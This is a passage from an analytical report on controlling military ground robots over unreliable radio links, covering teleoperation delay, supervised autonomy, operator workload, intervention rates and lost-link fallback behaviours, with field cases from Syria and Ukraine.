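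The operator can compensate for the delayed picture by driving more slowly, or by driving a short distance, stopping and waiting for the picture to catch up, which researchers call "move and wait". This second method makes control stable again but takes much longer. A vehicle that drives one metre at 3.6 km/h, then stands for one second until the picture arrives and another while the operator decides, needs three seconds per metre and averages 1.2 km/h. A 5 km supply run then takes more than four hours instead of less than an hour and a half, and the vehicle is exposed to enemy drones all that time.

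### Experiments with delay

Chen and colleagues had ten people drive a simulated robot along a set route with a joystick, as quickly and accurately as they could. The researchers delayed the commands by 0 to 500 ms, in steps of 100 ms, and recorded the drivers' brain activity. Drivers slowed down and strayed further from the route as the delay grew. Both effects first became statistically significant between 200 and 300 ms. The brain recordings changed at shorter delays, between 100 and 200 ms, in a way that earlier studies linked to higher mental workload. Drivers may therefore be working harder even at delays too short to show in their driving.

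Chen and colleagues suggest 400 ms as the maximum allowable delay, because speed and brain activity did not change significantly between 400 and 500 ms. This seems too generous, since performance had already dropped at 300 ms. With only ten participants, a small further decline could have gone unnoticed. The delay was constant and affected only the commands, whereas a real link also delays the video, and by varying amounts. A better limit is probably 200 to 300 ms for everything in the loop except the operator, though the steering alone could exceed that in the 5G test.

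*A Neural Network Based Teleoperation for Remote Controlled Vehicles* (2026) reports a similar result with a real vehicle at lower speeds. Operators drove a small vehicle round a closed track at 0.65 to 1.2 m/s, roughly walking pace. Without assistance, they could no longer keep it in its lane as delay and speed increased. With software helping to control it, the vehicle stayed on the track, though larger delays still made the faster runs harder.

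Other software predicts what the vehicle will do so that the operator does not have to. Results from before 2025 were mixed. In *Physics-Informed LSTM-Based Delay Compensation Framework for Teleoperated UGVs* (2024), every operator took longer to complete a test track when there was a delay, but the predictor brought a significant improvement only for operators 1 and 4. Predictions are also based on a model of the vehicle or on its recent behaviour, so they cannot account for a change in the ground ahead, such as a patch of soft mud.

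### What the picture leaves out

Chen and colleagues varied the delay but not the video quality, which may matter more to operators. In the catheter study, participants' confidence correlated strongly with video quality (0.72 for clinicians and 0.74 for novices, where 1 is a perfect correlation) and less strongly with lower perceived delay (0.52 and 0.42). Steering a catheter is quite different from driving, and confidence is not the same as performance. Still, a designer with little radio capacity should not assume that the video with the least delay is best.

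Frame rate matters because the vehicle moves between frames. At 10 km/h, it travels 11 cm between frames if the camera sends 25 per second, and 56 cm if it sends five. A fist-sized stone could go from clearly visible to under the track in a few frames.

A limited field of view also hides the ground near the vehicle. A camera 60 cm above the ground, looking straight ahead with a vertical field of view of 40 degrees, shows no ground closer than about 1.6 m. The operator has to remember what was there. A wider lens shortens this gap but spreads the same number of pixels over a larger scene, so distant obstacles are harder to make out.

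Slope is particularly easy to misjudge. The camera tilts with the vehicle, so a steep bank can look like flat ground once the vehicle is on it, unless the horizon is in view. A driver on board would feel the tilt. Scale is also hard to judge because a single camera has no stereo vision, so a small rock nearby can look like a large one further off.

In an article for the Modern War Institute, Jorge Rivero, a retired US Marine and bomb-disposal technician, describes operating a Talon robot remotely in Afghanistan in 2013. He spent nearly forty minutes moving it down a shallow ravine towards a suspected bomb. None of its four cameras showed clearly what its tracks were about to hit, so every few metres he stopped and switched between the pictures to try to work out the shape of the ground. The rest of his team waited in the open. They could see the surroundings only by raising a camera on a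 mast from their armoured vehicle.

A small aerial drone now does the job of that mast and can follow the robot. Its view from above shows the track ahead, the ground beside and behind the vehicle, and anyone approaching. It also helps the operator judge scale, because the robot is in the picture. Slopes look flat from directly overhead, so the pilot may have to view the robot from the side.

A reconnaissance drone that accompanies a ground robot needs its own pilot and its own link. In *Russia and Ukraine wage high-tech war in the 'death zone'*, Indyukhova (2026) describes watching a Ukrainian crew send out a supply robot called "Dream", whose operator sat 40 km away. A second command post flew the reconnaissance drone. Halfway through the trip, Dream had to stop because an enemy combat drone was in the area. About an hour later an attack set its cargo on fire. The overhead view had given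 the crew a warning, but they could only watch the fire on their screens.

Ground robots therefore take many people and much skill to operate. A Ukrainian official quoted in Washington Technology's *A Ukrainian ground robot defended a position from Russian assault* (2026) calls it a misconception that any drone pilot can simply sit down and run a ground-robot mission, because there are many more obstacles on the ground. Lowy Institute's *Ukraine ground robots are increasingly going offensive* cites a soldier whose unit used one Termit supply robot for 18 sorties in a month, with 88.5 hours on the move, an average of nearly five hours per sortie. Under pure teleoperation, somebody has to watch the video feed for all of that time.

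### Showing the operator where the signal is

An operator who is busy with the terrain can easily drive the vehicle out of radio coverage. Many control stations show signal strength as a row of bars, as on a mobile phone. The bars show when the signal is weak, but not which way to drive to improve it.

Parasuraman, Caccamo and colleagues (2017), in *A New UGV Teleoperation Interface for Improved Awareness of Network Connectivity*, built a display that adds the direction. (This is Ramviyas Parasuraman, not the Raja Parasuraman who worked with Sheridan.) They put a directional antenna on each corner of a small robot and a fifth antenna in the middle for the control link itself. The signal's rise from left to right follows from the differences between the corners:

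rise = [(front right − front left) + (back right − back left)] ÷ (2 × antenna spacing)

The same calculation with the front and back readings gives the rise in signal strength along the vehicle, and the two results together give a direction. Radio reflections make the signal fluctuate over short distances, so the software averages the readings over about ten wavelengths, or 1.25 m at 2.4 GHz. In tests, the direction was off by less than 12 degrees on average. It sometimes pointed to a doorway that the radio waves were coming through instead of to the transmitter, which is arguably what an operator needs.

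The result appears as a coloured frame around the video, green towards the stronger signal and red towards the weaker one, which leaves the centre of the screen free for driving. This is sensible because operators in earlier studies cited in the paper spent up to 49% of mission time working out the robot's situation.

The researchers tested the display with 24 people, most of whom had little experience with robots, and obtained usable data from 20. Ten of these had the coloured frame as well as signal bars, and the other ten had only the bars. Each had up to three minutes to find symbols in a maze with patchy reception, and a trial ended early if the robot lost its link.

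| Average result | With coloured frame | Bars only | Significant at the 5% level? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbols found | 4.5 | 2.6 | Yes |
| Length of trial | 168 s | 121 s | Yes, narrowly |
| Distance driven | 8.8 m | 5.3 m | Yes |
| Collisions | 0.8 | 0.4 | No |
| Error in locating the transmitter | 1.4 m | 2.5 m | No |
| Operators who lost the link | 4 of 10 | 6 of 10 | No |

The paper concludes that the display "significantly reduces connection loss", but its own test does not support this. A difference of two people out of ten could easily be chance. If everyone who kept the link used the full three minutes, the six people with bars who lost it did so after 81 seconds on average, and the four with the coloured frame after about 150. Parasuraman and colleagues think these four took more risks near the end, after finding most of the symbols. So the display probably helped people choose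 when to risk the link. The longer trials also explain much of the difference in symbols found, since the rate per minute was only about 1.6 against 1.3.

A maze with one Wi-Fi router is an easier radio environment than a battlefield. The display should work best where the signal fades gradually. Behind a bank or a row of trees, the signal may drop within a metre or two, before the averaged reading shows the change. Jamming is a harder problem, because a strong signal is of little use if the interference is stronger. The display also relies on the link it is meant to protect, so it only helps if the operator turns the vehicle round while the picture is still arriving.

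### Uran-9 in Syria

Russia's Uran-9, an armed ground robot the size of a small tank, is the best-known failure of teleoperation in combat. Its designers intended it to work up to 3 km from its operator. At a conference in St Petersburg in April 2018, A. P. Anisimov, a researcher at the Russian Defence Ministry's 3rd Central Research Institute, presented the figures from its trial in Syria.

Bendett (2018), in *Russian Ground Battlefield Robots*, and Defence Blog's *Syrian combat trials expose flaws in Russia’s unmanned mini-tank* give the same numbers from the talk. Among low-rise buildings, the operator could control the vehicle from an average of only 300 to 500 m away, 83% to 90% less than the intended range. During the trial, the operator lost control of the vehicle 17 times for up to one minute and twice for up to an hour and a half.

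The two accounts agree, which confirms what Anisimov reported, but both rest on the same talk. Neither gives the number of missions or hours needed to calculate a failure rate from the 19 losses. The losses do show that link outages can vary widely in length. In total, the 17 short ones lasted at most 17 minutes and the two long ones at most three hours. A vehicle that stopped and waited for a minute would have been back under control in 17 cases but of no use in the other two.

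Anisimov worked for the customer and had little reason to overstate the vehicle's performance. C4Defence's *Russia’s Uran-9 to be upgraded* (2018) reports that an industry source told Jane's the vehicle had "demonstrated high performance" in Syria. But the same source said that industry was working to increase the range, which is more consistent with Anisimov's account than with the praise. According to European Security & Defence, there was no sign by May 2024 that Russia had sent the Uran-9 to fight in Ukraine.

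Besides the radio problems, the cannon misfired and could be used only while the vehicle stood still, the running gear was unreliable, and operators could not identify targets beyond 2 km through the sights. Anisimov also expected a remote operator to have trouble understanding events around the vehicle and responding in time. He concluded that such machines would not be effective in combat for another 10 to 15 years. Until then, he recommended one-time and preferably stationary use, alongside other forces and with a repair crew close by.

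### The Droid's 45 days

About seven years later, the NC13 company of Ukraine's 3rd Assault Brigade and the corps above it reported that a Droid TW 12.7 operated by the company had held a position for 45 days, a role close to that stationary one. No independent observer has confirmed the claim. The Droid TW 12.7, made by the Ukrainian company DevDroid, is a tracked robot with a heavy machine gun. It costs $26,000 to $29,000 and carries 300 rounds, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian combat robot equipped with Browning 12.7 mm heavy machine gun*.

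The date of the mission is uncertain, but the 45 days fell between September and mid-November 2025 if Euromaidan Press and the company's commander, Mykola Zinkevych, are both right. Euromaidan Press had the story by 20 November, which rules out the December date given in Business Insider's *A Ukrainian unit told us how its lone gun-toting robot fought off*. Zinkevych says the company was founded only in September, which makes Washington Technology's summer date unlikely. December would then be when the corps released its video.

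"Held a position" also needs qualification. Zinkevych told Business Insider that the robot went to several positions, each time at the request of a local command and observation post. UNITED24 Media's *Ukrainian Ground Drone With Machine Gun Defends Frontline Position Solo* says it was deployed daily to a contested sector. Every 48 hours it left to be serviced by a crew sheltering about 4 km from the line of contact. Servicing took four hours at first and two after the unit bought spare batteries, so the robot was away for 4% to 8% of the time, not counting travel.

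The operator controlled the robot by radio from some 10 km away, Washington Technology reports. DevDroid gives its range as up to 15 miles (24 km). The company also says the robot can set its own course with artificial intelligence, but it is unclear how much the unit used this. Aerial drones watched the area continuously. When they detected movement and the crew confirmed a threat, the operator received the signal and fired. The robot therefore did not have to find the enemy with its own cameras, something the Uran-9 did poorly.

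The two cases are hard to compare because the unit's accounts don't include a count of link losses, whereas Anisimov recorded 19. But the Droid's task was much better suited to teleoperation. A robot that mostly stands still can be positioned where reception is good, and a half-second delay does not cause it to drive into a ditch. The Droid's success is decent evidence for remotely operated guns in prepared positions with drones overhead, but it is little evidence for teleoperated driving over several kilometres of unfamiliar ground.

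### The case for a human driver

Despite these handicaps, armies still have good reasons to keep a person at the controls, the first of which is judgement. An experienced driver can often tell a puddle from a flooded crater, or see that a plank will not bear the vehicle's weight, without the help of software trained to recognise either. Driving software may come closer to this judgement as it improves, but a mistake on rough ground can mean losing the vehicle, because nobody can easily recover it.

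People are harder to judge than terrain, because a figure beside the track may be an enemy soldier, a wounded comrade or an elderly resident who has refused to leave. Olena Kryzhanivska, the defence analyst who first reported the Droid mission, told Washington Technology that Ukrainians oppose letting ground robots decide to strike, because children and elderly people still live where the forces operate. This argument is strongest for armed robots, but it also applies to supply robots, which can run over someone lying in the grass.

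Remote driving keeps a human driver's judgement without putting the driver in the vehicle. RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026) concedes that ground robots do not drastically reduce the number of people an army needs, but if the enemy destroys the robot, the operator is not killed with it. That protection may justify using two operators and a drone pilot to deliver a load that one truck driver could have carried.

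While the radio link holds, teleoperation also makes it fairly easy to establish who is responsible for the vehicle's actions. An operator commands each movement, and a log of commands and video can show who that was and what was on the screen. The operator may have had a poor picture or bad advice from the drone pilot, but an investigator can at least ask them. When software drives the vehicle, the investigator has to consider the commander who switched it on, the engineers who wrote it and the officials who approved it.

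## Supervised action

In supervised action, the vehicle drives itself on a task set by the operator, who watches and can take over. Each such takeover is called an intervention. The operator still makes decisions, but only every ten seconds, every kilometre or once per mission. A short gap in the radio link therefore does no harm unless it comes when the vehicle needs the operator.

### Five ways to set the task

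| Form | What the person decides | What the vehicle decides | Link it needs to keep going |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point-and-go | The next point, usually within view of the camera | How to steer there | A picture and a short command for each point |
| Waypoint driving | A list of points, and perhaps areas to avoid | The path between the points | One message at the start, more if the plan changes |
| Following a leader | Which vehicle to follow; the leader's driver picks the route | Steering, speed and distance to the leader | None to the operator while it can track the leader |
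| Driving a mapped route | The route, and the speed on each section | Steering, and how to deal with obstacles missing from the map | None where map and software suffice; video where a person has to drive |
| Task given as a goal | The goal, the area and the limits | The route, and sometimes which vehicle does what | Messages when a person has to decide; often a link between vehicles |

The last column covers only what the vehicle needs to keep driving. A supervisor must also be able to see what it is doing. Sending one 100-kilobyte still picture every ten seconds would take up less than a hundredth of the 10 megabits per second that a Starlink terminal in Ukraine often provides, but the supervisor could miss a lot between pictures.

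**Point-and-go** is closest to teleoperation. The operator touches a spot in the camera picture and the vehicle drives to it. A "move and wait" driver who pauses for two seconds after every metre averages 1.2 km/h. With points 10 m apart, the average rises to 3 km/h, so a 5 km supply run takes an hour and forty minutes. The vehicle can also finish its ten metres if the picture freezes on the way, which would probably have helped on the casualty run near Kharkiv, where the connection dropped every five metres or so.

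**Waypoint driving** requires the vehicle to find its own way between points. Crandall and Goodrich's *Experiments in Adjustable Autonomy* describes a simple method for small robots with a ring of 16 sonars. The operator drops icons on a map to mark goals, directions and places to avoid. The software turns these into one proposed direction, which counts as a vote with a weight of 1.4. The seven sonars facing closest to that direction also vote. A sonar that detects something within 40 inches (1.0 m) votes against its own direction, more strongly the closer the object is. A sonar with more than 65 inches (1.65 m) of free space votes for its direction, and one with free space between those distances has no effect. The robot follows the sum of the votes.

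Voting alone would not be safe. With a post straight ahead and open ground on both sides, the votes to the left and right cancel out. The sonar facing the post has a vote of at most 0.8, against 1.4 for the proposed direction, so the robot would drive into the post. The software therefore also predicts where the robot will be a moment later and vetoes any direction that leads out of the area the sonars show to be free. The same procedure works with a joystick, which then supplies the first vote. The only difference between assisted teleoperation and waypoint driving can therefore be where the proposed direction comes from.

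**Following a leader** leaves the hardest decisions to whoever drives the first vehicle. *Joint Attention in Driver-Pedestrian Interaction* (2018) mentions four autonomous vans in a three-month driving challenge, each with five engineers on board. For most of the course, one van went ahead and assessed the road while the others followed. Followers may have trouble seeing through the leader's dust. The TerraMax, a driverless convoy vehicle described in GPS World's *Tomorrow's Driverless Convoy on the Road Today*, falls back on radar when dust blinds its cameras and laser sensors. It also has two forward cameras, one for day and one for night, in case a person has to teleoperate it.

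A project description published by Inknowvation, a database of small-business research awards, proposes a touch screen for directing the robot. The operator could click on a point, sketch a path, pick a lead vehicle, or tell the robot to follow video recorded by an earlier vehicle. With the video, the robot would not need a leader present at the same time.

**Driving a mapped route** extends the earlier vehicle's record to a model of the ground. The vehicle must know its position on this map. In *High-Speed All-Terrain Autonomy* (2026), a full-size off-road buggy drove itself over rough ground at 5 m/s (18 km/h) in one trial, with a safety driver on board. The researchers had given it the terrain and obstacles in advance. Its only sensor was a unit that combined satellite positioning with motion sensing and estimated its own accuracy at about 4 cm. GPS jamming could therefore end the drive,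 and the vehicle could not detect a new crater.

**A task given as a goal** leaves the most decisions to the vehicle, but someone still has to judge the result. Thorpe, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, expected that exploration, reconnaissance and surveillance would still need human supervision even as autonomy improved. A supply robot succeeds if it arrives, but a scouting robot may find something that only a person can interpret.

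### The point-and-go experiment of 2010

Supervised driving is an old way of coping with bad radio links. Witus, Ellis and colleagues (2010), in *Comparison of tele-operation and supervisory control for navigation and driving*, tested three versions of point-and-go against teleoperation, which was then the accepted way to control military ground robots in the field. They varied the quality of the link and the roughness of the terrain.

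The three versions differed in how the vehicle reached the chosen spot. One used visual dead reckoning, which estimates position from the distance and direction travelled, generally measured from successive camera pictures. The error in this estimate grows as the vehicle travels. The other two used visual servoing, in which the vehicle steers to keep the chosen spot in the right part of the camera picture.

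Rough ground matters for both methods. A flat screen does not show how far away a spot is, and the simplest estimate assumes level ground:

distance = camera height ÷ tan(angle below the horizon)

For a camera 60 cm above the ground, a spot 3 degrees below the horizon is 11.4 m away. If a bump tilts the camera by one degree when the operator clicks on the spot, the same calculation gives 8.6 m or 17.2 m, depending on the direction of the tilt. A vehicle that uses dead reckoning would keep this error for the whole approach. Visual servoing can correct it on the way, but it fails if the spot leaves the picture or looks like the grass around it.

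Witus and colleagues called their results preliminary, so the experiment is better evidence of what engineers were trying in 2010 than of which method works best. In a follow-up, *Methods for UGV teleoperation with high latency communications*, Witus, Hunt and Janicki (2011) combined supervisory control with a display that predicted the vehicle's current state and software that protected against typical errors of delayed driving. The software smoothed the joystick commands, allowed slower movements as the delay grew, and stopped the vehicle if the commands no longer matched the video.

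### The Lava regiment's 20 km

The ground robot that headlines called "AI-powered" in October 2026 drove a mapped route. According to LB.ua, the Lava regiment, an unmanned-systems unit of Ukraine's National Guard, announced on Facebook that the robot had completed a 20 km supply mission in the Kharkiv sector and had driven 93% of the way without the operator. The operator drove the other 1.4 km.

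The regiment described the method in two steps. First, a special ground robot drove the route and scanned it with lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, to build a 3D model. Then the supply robot followed the model, using its cameras to look for the road, verges and obstacles. The operator could adjust the track and set the speed for each section. The company Apex AI is developing the software, which the regiment helped to specify and test.

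In Censor.NET's *93% of route without operator*, Andrii Kopach, who commands the regiment's ground-robot battalion, says the operator "stops being a driver and becomes a dispatcher" and that such robots depend less on a continuous control link such as Starlink. This is plausible, since the robot had its route on board, but it still depended on a link for the 1.4 km that somebody had to drive, presumably by video. If the link was worst on that stretch, the robot would have been stuck there.

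Some reports exaggerated the announcement. UNIAN, a news agency, wrote that the vehicle had travelled nearly 20 km "without human intervention", but this was true only of 18.6 km, not of the whole mission. UA.News' *A Ukrainian ground drone carried out its first combat mission* attributes the claim of a world first to military officials, and no independent source seems to have checked it. Checking it would be difficult because Forterra, an American company that makes self-driving software, says it has completed 88 casualty evacuations in Ukraine, according to Military Times' *Forterra partners with Hypercraft on autonomous vehicle for high-risk missions* (2026). That figure does not show how much of the driving the software did.

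The 93% also leaves out the scanning run. Suppose an operator drove the scanning robot by hand over the whole 20 km, and the supply robot then made ten one-way trips with 1.4 km of manual driving each. Operators would have driven 34 of the 220 km by hand, or about 15%. If shelling changed the road so much that the regiment had to scan it again before every trip, the manual share would be over 50%. Mapping therefore suits a regular supply route much better than a single trip.

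### RACER at Fort Knox

RACER (Robotic Autonomy in Complex Environments with Resiliency), a programme the Pentagon's research agency DARPA started in 2021, develops off-road driving software that can run on any vehicle with suitable sensors. DARPA's *RACER's finish line* (2026) describes the software as independent of GPS and of routes mapped in advance. According to Digi24's *Pentagonul testează roboți de război care vânează ținte în grup, fără GPS*, the vehicles build their own maps as they drive.

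On 15 October 2026, an operator sent four RACER vehicles to search for targets at Fort Knox, Kentucky, after satellite images suggested a threat. One vehicle climbed a hill while three waited behind. Halfway up, it detected a possible target and stopped, and two others moved forward to support it, according to *Army tests autonomous robots that hunt enemy targets* (Campbell and Slayton, 2026). After a person approved the shot, a simulated rocket hit a target about 300 yards (275 m) away.

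The operator had little to do with the driving and only had to mark a grid over a passable corridor to set a route, according to OKDIARIO's *Cuatro vehículos autónomos de DARPA buscan objetivos solos en Fort Knox*, which relays the US Army's account. The robot sent the operator each detection as a small image cropped from its view. This is a sensible design for a weak link because a cropped still needs far less capacity than video, but it limits what the operator can judge because the crop leaves out the surroundings.

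The trial was a staged demonstration with invited guests. OKDIARIO notes that nobody has published hits, misses or response times. Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon tests pack hunting with autonomous war robots* reports that DARPA plans to have soldiers try the system in December, which may be a more useful test.

Forterra's self-driving software is on more than 200 military vehicles in active service, according to Military Times, and the company's mine-clearing pickup truck can drive itself or take an operator's commands. However, *U.S. military gearing up for unmanned ground vehicle demo* (Harper, 2026) reports that the Pentagon listed autonomous obstacle avoidance among the "desired" capabilities for a demonstration in October 2026. This suggests that buyers cannot yet take the capability for granted.

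### How often does a person step in?

The obvious measure is the mean distance between interventions:

mean distance = distance driven autonomously ÷ number of interventions

*Autonomous Vehicle Benchmarking using Unbiased Metrics* (2020) applied this measure and its time equivalent to a vehicle that delivered mail on a university campus in San Diego. The researchers also measured how much the vehicle depended on human driving and mapped where the interventions took place.

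Lava's 93% cannot replace this measure because, like the ALFUS share of interaction time, it does not show how the help is spread out. A vehicle that needs a person for one 1.4 km stretch might cover many kilometres without a radio link, while one that needs a person for 140 stretches of 10 m would travel about 130 m on average before needing help.

Lava's vehicle seems to have needed a human driver for only one long stretch, since UA.News mentions a single such section. One intervention in 18.6 km is very little evidence. If interventions happen at random at a steady rate, that result is compatible, at 95% confidence, with anything from one every 3 km to one every 700 km. The true rate is probably towards the worse end, since a unit is more likely to announce a good run than a bad one. The operator may also have corrected the track or speed without taking over, which the 93% figure would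 not reflect.

DARPA has published many distances for RACER but apparently no intervention rate. In March 2023, the vehicles covered 246 miles (396 km) in 24.6 hours in the Mojave Desert, according to HS Today's *RACER’s Off-Road Autonomous Vehicles Teams Navigate Third Test*. Nobody was on board, but a safety operator followed in another vehicle. The programme manager reported fewer interactions with the vehicles than before, and the next phase was to have "fewer interventions", but neither statement includes a number. By January 2026, DARPA was describing navigation "without human intervention" in the final tests. The Army's caption for a mine-clearing exercise, Davis (2025), in *RACER Autonomy Enhances 36th Engineer Brigade Live-Fire Exercise*, describes the vehicle as "semi-autonomous".

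Academic papers are more open about interventions, but their courses are small. *Model Predictive Control for Aggressive Driving Over Uneven Terrain* (2023) counts an intervention whenever the safety operator has to stop or swerve because the software made a poor or dangerous decision. It lists seven results, two with one intervention and five with none. Its definition is clear and stricter than Lava's, where the operator may have planned to drive the 1.4 km from the start. Comparing two rates without a shared definition is close to meaningless.

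### How many vehicles can one person supervise?

In the simplest model, each vehicle needs the operator for part of its mission and manages alone for the rest:

number of vehicles = total mission time ÷ time each vehicle needs attention

Fan-out is the number of vehicles one operator can control at once. If the robot in Lava's mission moved at a constant speed, the operator drove it for 7% of the time, so one operator could control at most about 14 such vehicles (1 ÷ 0.07). By comparison, the team near Kharkiv assigns two people to one vehicle.

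Fourteen is far too high in practice. The table uses an invented speed of 10 km/h because the reports on the Lava mission give no speed. Each row adds one complication to those above it.

| Assumption | Operator's time per vehicle | Mission time | Vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| The operator only drives the 1.4 km | 8.4 min | 120 min | 14 |
| The operator also needs 30 seconds to understand the situation first | 8.9 min | 120.5 min | 13 |
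| The operator also checks each self-driving vehicle for 3 seconds every minute | 14.5 min | 120.5 min | 8 |
| The operator also drives at only half the speed | 22.9 min | 128.9 min | 5 |

Monitoring makes the biggest difference here because it takes three seconds a minute for each vehicle throughout the mission. Switching would matter much more if each vehicle needed 140 short interventions instead of one long one. At 30 seconds each time, the operator would spend 70 minutes per vehicle getting oriented and could supervise only two vehicles, even without any monitoring.

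The calculation also assumes that only one vehicle needs help at a time. If 14 vehicles each need a driver 7% of the time, at random moments, two or more will need one at the same time about 26% of the time. With four vehicles, the figure is under 3%. Waiting vehicles add to the queue, so the real figures are higher.

When robots share a route, their spacing affects when each one needs the operator. Fourteen robots in a column would reach the difficult 1.4 km together. If they set off eight and a half minutes apart, the operator could drive them through one after another, and the ceiling of 14 would be almost realistic. Jamming would ruin this schedule because it can interrupt every vehicle in the area at once.

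Crandall and Goodrich compare a robot's neglect, roughly the time since its operator last attended to it, with a delay in the link. In their sketch, a teleoperated robot's effectiveness collapses almost at once as neglect increases, a waypoint robot's falls more slowly, and a fully autonomous robot's stays level but never gets as high. The curves are illustrative and not based on measurements. The comparison is still useful because a robot that can manage while its operator is busy with another robot can probably also manage a short link loss, although it cannot call for help during the loss.

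In practice, one operator supervises far fewer than 14 vehicles. A photo caption in Campbell and Slayton describes one operator supervising four vehicles at Fort Knox, but OKDIARIO describes several operators watching them from a room, so even the ratio of one to four is uncertain. Overland AI (2025), a company that grew out of RACER research, says soldiers took under three minutes to plan two simultaneous missions, with more than 20 checkpoints and five tasks for each vehicle. However, planning is the easy part for one operator to do for several vehicles, because it happens before anything has gone wrong.

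### Taking over

The formula assumes that the operator is ready when the vehicle requests help, but people are rather bad at staying ready. In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth had volunteers watch a pointer move in steps round a blank clock face for two hours and report the occasional double step. They missed noticeably more of the double steps after the first half-hour.

People supervising self-driving cars can also be slow to take back control. In a simulator study published in 2017 by Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton, drivers took between about 2 and 26 seconds to take over from an automated car when there was no emergency. Natasha Merat and colleagues found in 2014 that drivers needed some 35 to 40 seconds after a takeover before they steered steadily again. A robot at 10 km/h covers 72 m in 26 seconds and about 100 m in 35. In 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian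 in Tempe, Arizona, while the safety driver, whose only job was to watch, was looking at her phone.

Those drivers sat in the car, or in a simulator built like one. The operator of a ground robot cannot feel the slope or the mud, sees a delayed picture, and may have been looking at another vehicle. But a ground robot is slow and can usually stop safely, unlike a car on a motorway. Takeovers of ground robots may therefore be later and clumsier than those of cars but less dangerous, at least in terms of collisions. Because the software handles the easy stretches, an operator who drives only 1.4 km in every 20 gets little practice, all of it on the hardest ground.

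Switching between the two kinds of control can still be useful. *Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots* (Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin, 2019) reports two experiments modelled on disaster response, one with a simulated robot and one with a real one. Operators navigated better when they could switch between levels of autonomy at will than when they had a single mode, such as pure teleoperation. However, they chose when to switch, which an operator cannot do when a vehicle suddenly needs help after an hour of watching five screens.

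The best design is therefore for the vehicle to stop before it requests help, so that a slow takeover causes a delay instead of a crash. The lead vehicle at Fort Knox did this when it halted on the hill and waited for orders. Stopping leaves the vehicle exposed, however, and 40 seconds at a standstill in the open is a long time under enemy drones. A vehicle that detects its own uncertainty early could pick a better place to stop. According to DARPA, RACER's software already becomes more cautious when its evidence is ambiguous.

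On a mapped route, the planner can also schedule the takeover. A map of past interventions, like the one from the San Diego mail vehicle, shows where the next one is likely, so the operator can be watching the right screen a minute before the vehicle arrives. Witus and colleagues' 2011 limits on delayed joystick commands would also help in the first seconds after the takeover, when an operator is most likely to steer too hard.

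All of these remedies require a working radio link when the operator takes over. If the vehicle stops behind a bank and has no link, the operator will not receive its request for help.

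## What a vehicle can do when the link is lost

A vehicle can start a fallback behaviour only after its software detects that the link is lost. A lack of commands is weak evidence of this, because a supervisor may send none for minutes while the link is working.

### Heartbeat and timeout

Vehicles usually detect a lost link with a heartbeat, a short message that the operator's station and the vehicle send each other at regular intervals even if there is nothing to report. Many drones and small ground robots exchange messages in the MAVLink format. *Micro Air Vehicle Link (MAVLink) in a Nutshell* (Koubâa, Allouch and colleagues, 2019) describes the heartbeat as the most important MAVLink message. The heartbeat usually goes out once a second and gives the sender's type, mode and status. In MAVLink's first version it is 17 bytes long, so it uses 136 bits per second on a link that may also carry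 megabits of video.

A small message from the station can get through when video from the vehicle cannot. The vehicle then registers a working link and does not start its fallback, even though the operator sees a frozen picture. The same happens if the vehicle's transmitter fails but its receiver still works, because the vehicle detects a lost link only when messages from the station stop arriving. In either case, the operator may have to switch off the station to make the vehicle come back.

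The vehicle treats the link as lost when no heartbeat has arrived for a set time, the timeout. A short timeout causes false alarms. With one heartbeat per second, a share *p* of them lost at random and a timeout of *n* seconds, they occur on average every

1 ÷ [(1 − p) × pⁿ] seconds.

If the vehicle keeps following its last command after the link is lost, a long timeout lets it keep moving. The table is for a vehicle travelling at 10 km/h with a poor link that loses 20% of the heartbeats.

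| Timeout | False alarms | Distance before the vehicle reacts |
|---|---|---|
| 2 s | One every 31 s | 5.6 m |
| 3 s | One every 2.6 min | 8.3 m |
| 5 s | One every 65 min | 13.9 m |
| 10 s | One every 141 days of driving | 27.8 m |

By default, ArduPilot, an open-source autopilot that also runs on ground vehicles, waits five seconds before treating the operator's station as lost, according to ArduPilot's *Failsafes*. In that time, a vehicle near a ditch could drive into it. Even with a five-second timeout, losing half the heartbeats would cause a false alarm about once a minute, and more often on real links, which tend to lose messages in bursts.

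Two timers work better than one. *Safety (Failsafe) Configuration*, the manual for PX4, another open-source autopilot, recommends a short timeout for manual control because the vehicle follows the last stick position until the timeout expires. The vehicle then holds its position for a second period, the reaction delay, before it returns or takes another action the crew selected. The crew can lengthen this delay so that a brief loss of the link doesn't trigger that action. ArduPilot's *Plane Failsafe Function* also describes a two-stage response for aeroplanes. If contact returns during the first stage, the aircraft goes back to its previous mode. If the loss continues, it returns to the launch point by default.

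The first timer can be even shorter on the ground. A teleoperated vehicle receives steering commands many times a second, so it can stop after half a second without one. At 6 km/h, the supply robot would then have stopped little more than a metre past its last point of contact instead of 20 m. The second timer should be much longer, because a vehicle that drove back after each interruption would hardly have advanced on the casualty run near Kharkiv.

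Neither timer shows why the link was lost, because the vehicle detects only a missing heartbeat. ArduPilot's *GCS Failsafe* lists four possible causes: the operator has switched off the station, the vehicle is out of range, a radio has lost power, or a wire has come loose.

### The fallback behaviours

| Behaviour | Where the vehicle ends up | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Stop and wait | Where it detected the loss | Working brakes |
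| Continue to the last goal | At the goal | Its position, the goal and a way to avoid obstacles |
| Return to the last point of contact | Where the link last worked | A record of its route and of the link along it |
| Return to the start or a rally point | At a place the crew chose | Its position and a usable route |
| Search for signal | Not known in advance | Signal measurements, or a guess from the terrain |
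| Shut down | Where it detected the loss | Nothing |

**Stop and wait** is the simplest response. ArduPilot calls it Hold, and a ground vehicle can be set to enter it after five seconds without a heartbeat. The vehicle also stops when other fallbacks fail. ArduPilot's return modes need the vehicle's position, so a crew that tests them indoors, without satellite reception, may see the vehicle stop instead. By default, ArduPilot ignores a link failure if the vehicle is already in Hold, so a robot that its operator has parked to let an enemy drone pass will stay parked.

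**Continuing to the last goal** suits a vehicle that already drives itself. Madushanka, Scaciota and colleagues (2024), in *Real-Time Remote Control via VR over Limited Wireless Connectivity*, demonstrated this with a small indoor robot and an operator in a virtual-reality headset. The robot checks the connection every 0.1 seconds. If a check fails, it plans the shortest path to the last target the operator set and replans when its laser scanner detects an obstacle. The headset shows a virtual robot moving along the last known path at constant speed, so the picture does not freeze. This simulated motion is pleasant for the operator but slightly dangerous, because the real robot may be stuck. The demonstration produced no measurements.

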